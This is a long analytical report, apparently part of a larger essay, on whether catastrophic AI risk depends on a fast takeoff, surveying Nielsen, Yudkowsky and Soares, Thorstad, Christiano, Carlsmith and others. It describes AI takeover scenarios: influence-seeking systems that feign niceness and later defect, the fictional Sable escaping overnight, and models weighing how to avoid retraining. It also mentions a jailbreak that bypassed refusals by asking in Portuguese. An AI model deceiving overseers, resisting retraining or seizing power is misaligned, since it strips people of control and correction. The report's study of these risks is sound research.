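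Nothing on this list requires a sudden jump, so AI could be dangerous without one, but the danger might be much smaller. If several years separate one generation of systems from the next, engineers can find the equivalent of the makeshift radio in a weak system and fix it before they build a strong one.

Krakovna answered that governments and academia react slowly and might fail to keep up with an AI that reached human or superhuman level "over months or even years". This report counts a rise over months as a fast takeoff, so only the "years" part of her answer applies to a slow one. For that case she relies on people's poor record of coordinating and on the temptation for researchers to go too far. This is a claim about politics more than about AI, and someone with more faith in governments could accept all six dangers and still expect a slow takeoff to go well. Carlsmith's 2021 argument,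 which also assumes no fast takeoff, explains in much more detail how these dangers could lead to a catastrophe.

### Dangerous power without a rogue AI

In April 2025, four months before GPT-5, the scientist Michael Nielsen gave a different reason why people dismiss the risk too quickly. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) wrote that many of them doubt that AI will escape human control, so they also reject existential risk. He argued that control is not the fundamental issue. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that outperforms people in most fields, would give somebody or something enormous power to destroy, and he thinks this would threaten humanity whether people or machines held the power.

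Nielsen's main example is a doomsday cultist who asks an ASI to design a virus and help release it. He is thinking of groups like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that recruited scientists and attacked people with sarin gas in the 1990s. The AI in this example does exactly what its user wants. One AI company might train its systems to refuse, but armies, open-source developers or criminals could adapt the same methods to build systems that don't. Nielsen also thinks much alignment research makes matters worse, because a well-behaved AI is a better product and brings in more money for building stronger ones.

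He says ASI may be many decades away, but the concern would be the same if people eventually built it. His argument assumes that ASI exists, so it would not apply if AI progress stopped permanently before then. He accepts that people who expect AI never to become very capable have no reason to share his fear.

Nielsen has more trouble with takeoff speed. He considers what he calls the best sceptical response, that societies deal with threats as they appear. They could control the equipment for making viruses, screen orders for genetic sequences, and use AI in their own defence. He agrees that this approach has worked for thousands of inventions. His first objection is that it assumes AI will improve slowly enough for institutions to adapt. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, an expert in explosives, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. So Nielsen relies on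 sudden progress at the point in his argument where a slow takeoff would help societies most.

Nielsen also argues that even in a slow takeoff, some simple weapons may be very hard to defend against, however much warning the defenders get. If there is a cheap technology that could kill most of humanity, reaching it over 20 years is not much better than reaching it over two. He doesn't claim to know that such a technology exists. In a postscript he imagines somebody in 5000 BCE hearing that individuals would one day have a thousand times more destructive power. That person would surely have predicted ruin, and would have been wrong, because people developed the rule of law and the separation of powers. Those institutions took thousands of years to develop, though, so the example is less reassuring if change is fast.

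Nielsen also predicted that, in the short term, people who worry about existential risk would mostly "keep seeming wrong". He expected the early benefits of AI to be large and existing institutions to solve many of the early problems. The mood after GPT-5 fits this prediction, but it would also fit if the worriers were wrong, so a few good years are weak evidence for either side.

Krakovna and Nielsen both wrote before August 2025, so they were not answering Sacks. Zvi answered Sacks and Krishnan by name, and argued mainly about the pace of progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, by then best known as the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, called Sacks's and Krishnan's posts "deranged and/or dishonest". The point about misuse would have answered Sacks more directly, because a cultist with a capable and obedient AI doesn't need one company's model to be far ahead of the others.

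### Whether the starkest warning needs a fast takeoff

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue, with near certainty, that building superintelligence with methods like today's will cause human extinction. Their argument should be the version of the case for catastrophic AI risk most likely to depend on a fast takeoff, but people within the safety community disagreed about whether it does.

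In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier said that Yudkowsky's arguments depend on fast takeoff, though he had told her they don't. She worries about superintelligent AI too, so she had no interest in helping the slowdown argument. She objected to the book's claim that humanity gets only one shot at the real test. In her view, this follows only if superintelligence will be so different from earlier systems that studying them teaches us almost nothing. If AI improves continuously, even fairly fast, researchers will have more than one attempt.

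Max Harms, who works at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He pointed out that its fictional scenario deliberately features AIs that can't improve themselves much and that become vastly superintelligent only after humanity has lost power. He said the book's argument holds however fast AI improves, because machines can eventually surpass people at everything, developers don't know how to give them human values, and nearly any goal gives a machine reasons to seek power. After the first failure with a system able to take over the world, he argued, nobody would be left in a position to correct it.

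Harms also used an asteroid analogy, but to make a different point from Russell's. If astronomers detect an asteroid late, engineers may have only one chance to deflect it. Experience with earlier spacecraft improves their odds but doesn't give them a second chance. Harms agreed that slow progress would help, and he supports policies that slow AI down, but he doubts whether safety methods that work on one generation of AI will still work on the next.

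In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier withdrew her claim that the book depends on "FOOM", the most extreme version of an intelligence explosion. She still thought its story required a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and the systems before it.

As Harms says, even a perfectly smooth path will include a first system strong enough to take over. But the system just before it will be almost as strong, and developers will have had the chance to study it. Whether studying it helps depends on how AI systems behave near the threshold. Harms suggests that a system too weak to take over might never consider trying, because the attempt wouldn't get it anything it wants, while a slightly stronger one might start to plan. Behaviour would then change abruptly even though capability rose smoothly, and good results from the weaker system would be misleading. Harms doesn't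 claim to know that this will happen.

The book's near-certainty of disaster is therefore justified only if something stops lessons from carrying over, whether a jump in ability or a change in behaviour. The more modest claim that there is a serious chance of disaster requires much weaker assumptions. Sacks would have had to refute that claim to reach the conclusion that people drew from his post.

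### How safety advocates encouraged the confusion

Sacks did not invent the takeoff story. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors released in April 2025, describes AI systems that automate AI research, set off an intelligence explosion and then kill everyone. About a million people visited its website in the first few weeks.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project answered critics who expect AI to spread slowly, like earlier technologies. The group said its biggest disagreement with them was over AI self-improvement. It expected self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to make the critics' estimates of what AI can't do irrelevant. Anyone who had learned about AI risk from this group could reasonably have concluded that the case for concern depended on a fast takeoff.

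Other advocates stressed that the danger was imminent. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), an article from the same month as GPT-5, quotes Soares as saying that "we've run out of time" to develop adequate safeguards. It also quotes Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which had published Krakovna's essay. Tegmark thought the world was two years away from "something we could lose control over". Critics focused on the most prominent targets, and in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) reassesses the narratives of *AI 2027* and the book by Yudkowsky and Soares.

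Even so, Sacks's description fits *AI 2027* badly in one respect. Collier notes that its proponents expect several competing AIs to become more capable over years, so competition between closely matched companies doesn't contradict it. And no model released in August 2025 could have refuted a scenario whose main events are set in 2027.

Toner told *MIT Technology Review* that aggressive timelines could set safety advocates up for a "boy-who-cried-wolf" moment. If 2027 passes without AGI, people may stop listening to safety advocates, including researchers who never gave that date or gave it only a modest probability.

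In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that people who wanted to slow AI down have already sped it up by persuading investors and the White House that language models would soon change everything. He suspects that such claims help explain why Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, reacted so aggressively when Anthropic refused to let the government use its AI for mass surveillance or for drones with no human in control. But AI companies were also making grand promises, and Marcus gives no way to tell how much the warnings added.

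His own position is awkward for the slowdown argument, because he accepts its premise about timing but still wants society to work much harder on AI safety. In the summer of 2025 he thought that forecasts of AGI within two or three years didn't "even pass the sniff test", partly because language models at the time invented facts and couldn't reliably follow the rules of chess. Asked about a range of 4 to 15 years, he said that 8 to 15 was closer to something he could agree with. But he considers even a longer timeline short, writing that "even if we have 10-20 years, it's not a lot."

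## How much of the risk depends on a fast takeoff

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that a fast takeoff would be more dangerous than a slow one. The argument from slow progress requires the stronger claim that nearly all of the danger comes from a fast takeoff, so that little remains once one looks unlikely. Whether that is true depends on what speed contributes to the danger.

### What speed adds to the danger

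A fast takeoff leaves less time to correct mistakes. Developers who find a flaw in a system's behaviour have to work out the cause, change the training, test the result and persuade other companies to do the same. If one round takes nine months (an invented figure), a four-year takeoff allows five rounds and a two-month takeoff allows none. AI could speed up the technical work, but courts and treaty negotiations would probably still move at their usual pace.

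*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during a takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so it would be worth trading some years before takeoff for years during it. This is plausible for research, because researchers could then experiment on systems close to the dangerous ones, but a slow takeoff doesn't guarantee enough time.

A short takeoff also gives people fewer warnings. If AI systems at the relevant level cause one serious but survivable accident a year on average, at random times, the chance that a takeoff of *t* years passes without one is e^(−*t*), which is about 2% for four years and 85% for two months. The real gap is probably smaller, because a faster takeoff would pack more AI activity into each month. An accident also helps only if people respond to it. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms writes that developers already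 notice a steady trickle of red flags, but that these haven't been blatant enough to make most developers change course.

A fast takeoff can also turn a lead of a few months into a commanding one, and Bostrom's original argument relied on this. He thought a takeoff lasting days or months would probably leave one project dominant over the whole world and its AI unconstrained. A slower takeoff gives competitors time to catch up and governments time to intervene.

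An AI system might gain power without such a lead, though. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini treat power-seeking AI and an intelligence explosion as two separate arguments. An explosion would be one way for AI to become capable enough to seize power. But software is easy to copy, so a large population of cooperating AIs could have great power even if no single one was brilliant. People might also hand over power because the systems are useful, as when an army lets AI control its drones.

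Finally, takeoff speed affects how long developers can use AI to make later systems safer. If AI as good as human researchers exists for several years before anything much stronger, developers can use it to study, test and monitor its successors. If that period lasts three weeks, they will have little time for this work. Even with several years, they could use these systems to make AI more capable instead, because that is more profitable. They would also have to trust safety research done by systems that might have the same flaws they were looking for.

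Collier's argument relies heavily on this intermediate period. In her reply to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she argues that AI could exceed human experts across a wide range of abilities and still be unable to take over the world. Takeover stories often involve an AI designing biological weapons or machinery, but the biologists she consulted doubted that anyone could do this without many slow real-world experiments. The outcome of the intermediate period would depend on what people did, with AI helping them.

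All four effects concern people's ability to respond. Speed matters much less if somebody can cause the harm with existing AI, or if governments see a problem clearly for ten years and do nothing.

### The case for putting nearly all the danger in the fast case

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) makes the most careful academic argument against a fast takeoff. Thorstad grants that AI may reach roughly human intelligence, but he disputes the claim that self-improvement will then quickly make it orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

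He first asks for unusually strong evidence because the growth would be so unusual. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. Growth that looks explosive often levels off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model projected that it would reach infinity in 2026.

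His other objections give reasons to expect AI to level off too:

- **Good ideas get harder to find.** In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one.
- **One slow step can hold up everything else.** The share of AI research that people still have to do is one such limit. Thorstad also doubts that anyone could make mining, factory construction and power generation all thousands of times more efficient overnight.
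- **Growth runs into physical limits.** The best chips already have transistors only about ten atoms across.
- **More computing power doesn't bring proportionally more intelligence.** In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, exponential growth in computing has produced roughly linear gains in performance.

The last of these depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are designed so that every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 400 points every few years therefore improves linearly in rating and exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. Neither scale is obviously the right one for measuring intelligence.

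The argument that ideas are getting harder to find is stronger. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on research. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can reply that AI would supply an enormous new research workforce. Thorstad answers that the problems themselves are hard, so AI researchers will face the same difficulty. Both are right, and the outcome depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. We can't determine that from historical data on human researchers.

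Thorstad's objections should lower anyone's estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff, but by less for a short burst of progress than for the long explosion he has in mind, which leads to vastly superhuman AI. He concedes that diminishing returns may not be a severe obstacle to research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A takeoff that ended after four months might still produce AI able to outmanoeuvre governments.

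He also anticipates the reply that AI could be dangerous without an intelligence explosion, and welcomes attempts to make that case, including Carlsmith's. He thinks anyone making it faces three difficulties. First, they have to explain how an AI would come to dominate everyone else when rivals have time to compete and people have time to react. Second, they have to show that an AI with ordinary abilities, such as hacking, making money and influencing people, could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He says even deliberately using every existing nuclear weapon would probably not do that. Third, if the danger is far off, they have to explain why anyone should work on it now, with methods that may not fit future AI, instead of leaving it to richer and better-informed generations.

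These demands are reasonable, but they support the slowdown argument less than they seem to. The nuclear example shows how hard it would be to end humanity, but a full nuclear war would still be a catastrophe by any normal standard, including this report's, which counts mass death. The point about future generations depends on when takeoff begins, not how fast it is. A slow takeoff could begin next year, and then the problem could not be left to a future generation.

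El Louadi's paper treats *AI 2027* and the book by Yudkowsky and Soares as relying on the same chain of events, in which an intelligence explosion leads to a lethally misaligned superintelligence. El Louadi compares this chain with events from 2023 to 2025 and finds no sustained self-improvement, no AI with strategic awareness of its own and no lethal misalignment that people couldn't fix. El Louadi concludes that talk of extinction mainly distracts from surveillance and from the concentration of computing power in a few companies.

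The catastrophe had not started by the end of 2025, but neither the book nor the scenario predicted that it would have, so this is weak evidence about whether it will. The paper also fits poorly with arguments against regulation. The danger it emphasizes, extreme concentration of computing power, is already happening, according to El Louadi, and doesn't require a takeoff.

Some AI safety researchers also think that takeoff speed matters a great deal. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote in 2025 that whether someone's median forecast for AGI was 6 years or 15 made little difference to what people should do, unless there was a substantial chance of upheaval within about three years. He thought takeoff speeds were "much more important to argue about when making the case for AI risk."

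In February 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a short introduction to its views, and in August it reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay said that building smarter-than-human AI this decade would lead to an unprecedented catastrophe, and that MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at more than 90% unless governments acted. In the comments, one reader said he disagreed with the conclusions partly because the essay "effectively leans on very fast takeoff speeds". Another critic estimated that having three years with AI of nearly human ability would make an AI takeover about three times less likely.

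Anyone who accepts that a slow takeoff would cut the risk by a factor of three should be relieved by good evidence of one, but a third of the danger would remain. The reader who complained about takeoff speeds also said he would have been less critical if MIRI had claimed only that AI seems extremely dangerous and human survival seems uncertain. Neither critic was offering support for the slowdown argument.

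### What Yudkowsky and Soares claim about speed

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares state that their arguments don't require an AI that improves itself and becomes superintelligent at unprecedented speed. They think this is fairly likely, but their arguments only require AI to keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people. They write that whether this happens quickly or slowly "doesn't matter much".

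They think the speed of takeoff affects when to act. They note that a human brain is three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's but otherwise very similar, and that this modest difference was enough to take people to the moon. Nobody knows whether AI is close to a comparable threshold. They compare waiting for obvious signs to watching early humans make fire and asking to be woken when humans are halfway to the moon. The possibility of a fast takeoff is therefore a reason to hurry, even for someone who thinks it unlikely.

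MIRI's stated position is clear, but some of its supporting arguments fit a fast takeoff much better than a slow one. The 2025 introduction says that human-level AI will probably lead quickly to superintelligence, and that researchers will have little time to try things out and no experience of solving the problem on weaker systems. One of its examples is Go, where AI went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest within a year. The critics replied that progress had been slower in chess, mathematics, essay writing and programming. If AI takes ten years to cross the human range, researchers will have plenty of time to try things out.

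Yudkowsky defended the argument with a story about a city that raises a baby dragon, which makes much the same point as Harms's asteroid. Whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade, the city eventually has to rely on what it learned from the baby, and it can't survive being wrong. He imagined two dozen things changing between AI that can't take over and AI that can. Careful researchers might see 12 of them in weaker systems and think of another 6 in advance, which still leaves 6 they would miss. He doubted that even two thirds of the safety methods developed on weaker AI would carry over, and thought two thirds would not be enough.

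The critic replied that two situations can differ in ways that don't matter. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. To show that safety methods will fail on stronger AI, Yudkowsky has to name a change that would break them. The obvious candidate is an AI that wants power and behaves well until it can take it, which would be a serious problem at any speed of AI progress. But if developers had tested their methods on many generations of AI, and the methods had kept working up to systems able to replace AI researchers, the critic thought they would probably still work after one more tenfold increase in computing power.

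Collier found the same tension in the book's story about an AI called Sable, which thinks overnight, works out how to escape, and starts taking over the world. She argued that if Sable was only a stronger version of familiar systems, lessons from those systems should help contain it. A defender of the book agreed that Sable's thoughts were not new, since AI models had considered how to avoid retraining as early as 2024, but replied that safeguards had already failed in ways nobody expected. For example, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, and users got around this by asking in Portuguese.

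The safeguard in that example failed, but the failure was harmless, and companies could then fix it. A slow takeoff would allow more failures of this kind before one was fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently say that their argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion, but without one they have to explain why developers would learn so little from a long series of repairs.

### The arithmetic of the remaining risk

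The disagreement becomes easier to see with a formula. Let *C* be a catastrophe caused by AI and *F* a fast takeoff. Then

P(*C*) = P(*F*) × P(*C*|*F*) + P(not *F*) × P(*C*|not *F*)

P(*F*) is the probability of a fast takeoff, and P(*C*|*F*) is the probability of a catastrophe if there is one. The second half of the formula uses the probability that there is no fast takeoff and the probability of a catastrophe in that case. The formula is a basic rule of probability, so everyone in the debate has to accept it, whatever probabilities they assign.

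Suppose, using invented figures, that a fast takeoff has a 30% chance of happening and would bring a 30% chance of catastrophe, while all other futures carry a 5% chance. The total risk of catastrophe is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.125, or 12.5%. If someone cuts their estimate of a fast takeoff to 5% after seeing several years of steady progress, the total falls to 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0625, or 6.25%.

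The good news halved the total risk, and the share due to a fast takeoff fell from 72% to 24%. The total is still above 5%, and even ruling out a fast takeoff completely would not bring it below 5%.

The result changes a great deal with the danger somebody assigns to futures without a fast takeoff. In this table, which uses the same invented figures otherwise, a fast takeoff always carries a 30% chance of catastrophe:

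| Chance of catastrophe without a fast takeoff | Total if a fast takeoff has a 30% chance | Total if it has a 5% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10% | 16% | 11% |
| 5% | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 1.6% |

The top row assumes, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that AI is equally dangerous at any speed, so evidence about speed doesn't change the risk. Their own figures would be far higher. The second row uses the critic's estimate that a slower takeoff is three times safer, which still leaves an 11% chance of catastrophe.

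The slowdown argument succeeds only in the bottom row, which assumes that futures without a fast takeoff are almost perfectly safe. In that case, the same news removes more than four fifths of the risk. The remaining 1.6% comes almost entirely from the chance that a fast takeoff still happens. If that chance fell to 1%, the total risk would be about 0.4%. A government might still want to act on a 0.4% chance of mass death, but it could reasonably rank other problems higher.

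Anyone who makes the slowdown argument is therefore implicitly committed to a figure near 0.1%. Thorstad gives reasons for a low figure. Sacks's post was about the other half of the formula, and modest improvements in GPT-5 can't show that a slow takeoff would be safe.

The fall from 30% to 5% also strongly favors the argument. In the earlier clustering example, similar scores among rival models lowered the chance of a later takeoff from 20% to 18%. If the evidence from 2025 cut a 30% estimate by the same proportion, to 27%, the total in the 5% row would fall from 12.5% to 11.75%.

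"Not *F*" also combines two futures with different risks, a plateau and a slow takeoff. Suppose these are equally likely, with a 1% chance of catastrophe in a plateau and 9% in a slow takeoff. The average is the 5% in the first example. Now suppose evidence of steady progress lowers the chance of a fast takeoff to 5% but also rules out a plateau, the safest future. The chance of catastrophe without a fast takeoff rises from 5% to 9%, and the total risk is 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.09, or about 10%, only slightly below the earlier 12.5%.

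METR's measurements in August 2025 showed GPT-5 on trend, with no sign of an explosion or a plateau. Anyone who considers only the lack of an explosion will overestimate how much the risk fell. If advanced AI arrives later, takeoff could still be fast or slow, though the delay may make catastrophe less likely in either case if people use the extra time.

### How researchers divide the risk

A few surveys indicate what researchers believe, though none can supply the right numbers. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues polled people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of human-level AI. More than half gave a weaker version of the argument for an intelligence explosion a probability above 40%. Two years is longer than the days or months that count as a fast takeoff here, so the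 10% figure probably overstates how likely respondents thought one was. The survey is also ten years old, and few of the respondents can have imagined today's systems.

In a survey published in 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. Seventy-five replied. One scenario was the classic story in which a single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Others included a more gradual loss of control to AI systems, war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse.

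The researchers disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely, and most were very unsure of their own estimates. These full-time researchers saw fast takeoff as one of several candidates, so it is wrong to say that the field's concern depends on it. But they had chosen to work on AI risk, and the question told them to assume a catastrophe. Their answers show how they divided the risk among scenarios, but not how large it is. Someone who thinks the total risk is one in a million could divide it the same way.

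### Adding up separate routes

Each additional thing that could go wrong makes a disaster less likely if all of them must happen together, and more likely if any one of them is enough. Engineers who study accidents show both kinds of dependence in a diagram called a fault tree. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum have applied this kind of analysis to AI, and Kaj Sotala has written about AI catastrophe as a set of alternative scenarios.

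Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, cites their work and takes the fast scenario apart. In his account, "fast" means anything from minutes to a couple of weeks. A fast catastrophe is assured if all of these conditions hold:

1. A superintelligent AI exists.
2. It already has the knowledge it needs, or else it acquires that knowledge quickly.
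3. It quickly turns the knowledge into control over something dangerous.
4. The knowledge and control together are enough to cause a catastrophe.
5. Somebody misuses that ability quickly, or the AI does.

Luuk counts six conditions rather than five, because he separates having the knowledge from acquiring it. If each of the five conditions had a 70% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Sceptics often argue against the fast scenario this way, because each condition can be likely even when meeting all of them is unlikely.

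Luuk thinks the weakest step is acquiring new knowledge, because experiments take time no matter how clever the experimenter is. He models intelligence as skill at choosing which idea to test. An agent picks the best idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random from a pool in which a share *r* of the ideas would work. Its chance of picking an idea that works is β + (1 − β)*r*. The cleverer of two agents has a speed advantage equal to its chance divided by the other's.

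A very intelligent agent with β = 0.9 has an advantage of about 1.7 over an ordinary one with β = 0.1 if half of the ideas would work. The advantage rises towards a limit of 9 as good ideas become rare. But greater intelligence doesn't shorten the tests. In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time to finish when tests were slow, as in the physical world, compared with 9.4 when they were fast, as in software.

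The ceiling of 9 comes from how Luuk sets up the problem. A real superintelligence might invent quicker tests, run thousands at once, or think of ideas outside the pool. His result is still a useful answer to people who assume that a thousand times more intelligence means a thousand times faster progress. He accepts that it offers much less protection in purely digital domains, where experiments are cheap and quick, and AI research is largely digital.

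Luuk's model also includes ways to cause harm that need little intelligence. Someone with a reliable recipe and access to the right equipment can do enormous damage without discovering anything, and so can a person or AI that others have put in charge of something dangerous. Slow experiments don't prevent either. Luuk concludes that governments should worry more about what AI systems can access and control than about how intelligent they are, whatever the systems' level of ability.

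Refuting the fast scenario therefore doesn't rule out other routes to catastrophe. Zvi makes this point in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answering a reader who put the risk at 10% to 20% and argued that the danger would be much lower if the book was wrong about any one thing. Zvi objected that this assumes only one sequence of events leads to disaster, so that everyone is safe if any step in it doesn't happen.

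If there are *n* independent routes to catastrophe with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). Four routes at 2% each come to about 7.8%. This formula is easy to abuse. Ten routes at 10% each come to 65%, and anyone with some imagination can think of ten ways for AI to cause a disaster and assign each at least 10%.

One sceptic in the discussion under MIRI's essay called the whole approach a bait and switch. When he asked why he should worry about superintelligence without an intelligence explosion, people gave him a list of smaller problems, which he thought society could handle in the ordinary way, as it had with other technologies. His complaint is fair. If the only evidence for each problem is that nobody can rule it out, adding more problems doesn't make a strong case, and the same method would also have predicted disaster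 from electricity.

The routes are also correlated. Suppose all ten require AI to become much more capable than it is now, and this has a 10% chance of happening. Then the total risk from them can't exceed 10%, however many routes are on the list. A government competent enough to close one route would also probably do better at closing the others.

A list of routes to catastrophe is useful only if each route, on its own, has a plausible mechanism, some evidence that the mechanism works, and a reason to think that people wouldn't stop it in time. The routes also differ in how much further AI progress they require. An AI would have to be far more capable than the systems of 2026 to take control of the world, so a permanent plateau would probably prevent that. But a terrorist who uses AI to help make a weapon may not need any further progress.

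## Misaligned AI gaining control over years

Paul Christiano, who proposed the economic definition of slow takeoff, also wrote the best-known account of how people could lose control of AI during one, *What failure looks like* (2019). In it, companies and governments use AI widely for years, most of it seems to work, and people gradually lose the ability to correct it. He thinks failure probably won't look like the popular image of catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious AI surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.

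### Christiano's slow catastrophe

Christiano expects the problem to start with machine learning making people much better at achieving goals that are easy to measure than goals that aren't. Machine learning is an extremely powerful form of trial and error, which suits a goal like convincing Bob to vote for Alice, since you can try many messages and see which ones work. But you can't use trial and error to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because you can't quickly tell whether you succeeded.

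People will therefore give AI systems proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they want. Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a year and victims report 60% of them. Better policing that prevented a tenth of the crimes would reduce reports from 600 to 540. Making complaints so tedious that victims reported only 45% of crimes would reduce reports to 450 without preventing any crime. A system trained to minimise reported crime would choose the tedious complaints process. Christiano expects the same to happen with company profits, investment returns and legislation that has to appear helpful.

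In this scenario, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", people notice these failures for a while, choose better proxies and ban the worst abuses. But as the economy becomes more complicated, they need AI to fix the failures, and they have to train that AI on something measurable too. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really are getting richer.

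The second half of his story adds AI systems that seek influence. Training tries an enormous number of ways for a model to behave and keeps the ones that score well. If a model understands its situation and has its own aim, scoring well helps it pursue that aim, because people give more responsibility to systems that perform well. Training could therefore select an influence-seeking model as readily as an honest one.

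Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. One reason to worry is that many different aims would lead a system to seek influence, and only a few aims match what its developers intended. But training changes a model gradually, so it might learn roughly the right aims before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible but less likely that it would appear almost every time even if developers worked hard to prevent it.

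Such a system would be hard to find and remove. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. An inspector can catch the pretence only by understanding the situation better than the system does. Once AI is more sophisticated than people, the inspector must also be an AI, trained under the same pressures.

At first, the failures are small and separate, such as an automated company taking its customers' money and disappearing. People deal with these incidents one by one, and if they do it well, there may never be a medium-sized disaster that frightens them into doing more. Meanwhile, they come to depend on AI so heavily that they could not recover if many systems failed together. From then on, influence-seeking systems have much less reason to behave well. A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack causes a few of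 them to go wrong, the disruption sets off others, and people end up facing many capable systems they can't get rid of.

The correlation between failures matters a great deal. If a country depends on ten AI systems, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that all ten fail that year is 1 in 10²⁰. If all ten would defect in the same circumstances, and those circumstances have a 1% chance of arising, the chance that all ten fail is 1%.

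Christiano also describes a quieter ending, in which generals give an order to an automated army and nothing happens. One reader complained that his essay had led people to imagine a future without robot armies. The reader argued that any effective army would be robotic by then, so losing control of AI would mean losing control of military force.

Another reader replied that the traditional sudden catastrophe was still plausible. Christiano agreed that a fast takeoff would make matters worse. He said he had described something closer to "business as usual" so that people could separate doubts about whether there is any risk from doubts about things that would increase it, such as a fast takeoff, a war or widespread inattention. The slowdown argument conflates these two kinds of doubt. In the essay, he writes that he is "scared even if we have several years". In a later talk, *How Misalignment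 Could Lead to Takeover*, he said that he could remove almost any one of the factors he listed and some risk would remain.

This scenario is a story rather than a forecast, and Christiano says that any precise account of catastrophe is very unlikely to come true. Its most doubtful assumption is that people would keep handing over responsibility after years of visible trouble. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why they might be unable to take it back. Once the world has delegated its work to something like 100 billion AI workers, people have no other way to get it done, and the workers are powerful enough to stop anyone who tries to replace them. This explains why the last steps are irreversible, but people could still stop at an earlier one.

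### Carlsmith's argument without a takeoff

Christiano's story leaves open how probable such an outcome is. Carlsmith set out an argument in six steps and put numbers on it. He claims that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make plans, and that understand how having power would help those plans.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
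3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that sometimes do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do serious damage, more than a trillion dollars' worth in total.
5. This will continue until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

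Carlsmith gave the first step a probability of 65%, the second 80% and the third 40%, each assuming the earlier steps are true. Their product is about 21%. His total in 2021 was roughly 5%, which implies about a one in four chance that the last three steps are all true if the first three are. A year later he raised the total to more than 10%. He calls the numbers unstable and subjective, and they are mainly useful because a critic can point to the step that seems too high.

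None of the six steps includes a claim about speed. Carlsmith thinks even the fifth could happen slowly, despite the resistance a slow-moving AI should meet, because it doesn't require a single AI to take over. Humans could lose control to many competing AI systems with similar abilities, just as chimpanzees are powerless compared with people even though no single person rules the world. He considers the human position tenuous if nearly all of the most capable systems seek power in unintended ways and also drive most scientific and economic growth. A slow takeoff could produce both conditions.

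He uses another comparison with chimpanzees to explain why anyone would use such systems. He imagines scientists breeding chimps far cleverer than people and keeping them in a laboratory, where the chimps solve problems in return for food and entertainment. The chimps aren't loyal, but they can design vaccines and win elections for their clients. In the next pandemic, the pressure to use them would be enormous, and anyone who refused on principle might lose to a competitor who used them.

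The argument is far from a proof. Carlsmith himself puts the probability of the third step at less than 50%, and the probability that no such catastrophe happens by 2070 at about 90%, or slightly less. But his estimates contradict the claim that the danger disappears without a fast takeoff, unless someone can show that one of the steps is nearly impossible when progress is slow.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

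People often doubt the fifth step because they can't see how AI of roughly human ability could defeat humanity. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky assumes an AI that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer, and nothing more. He argues that the danger comes from how many copies of it there would be.

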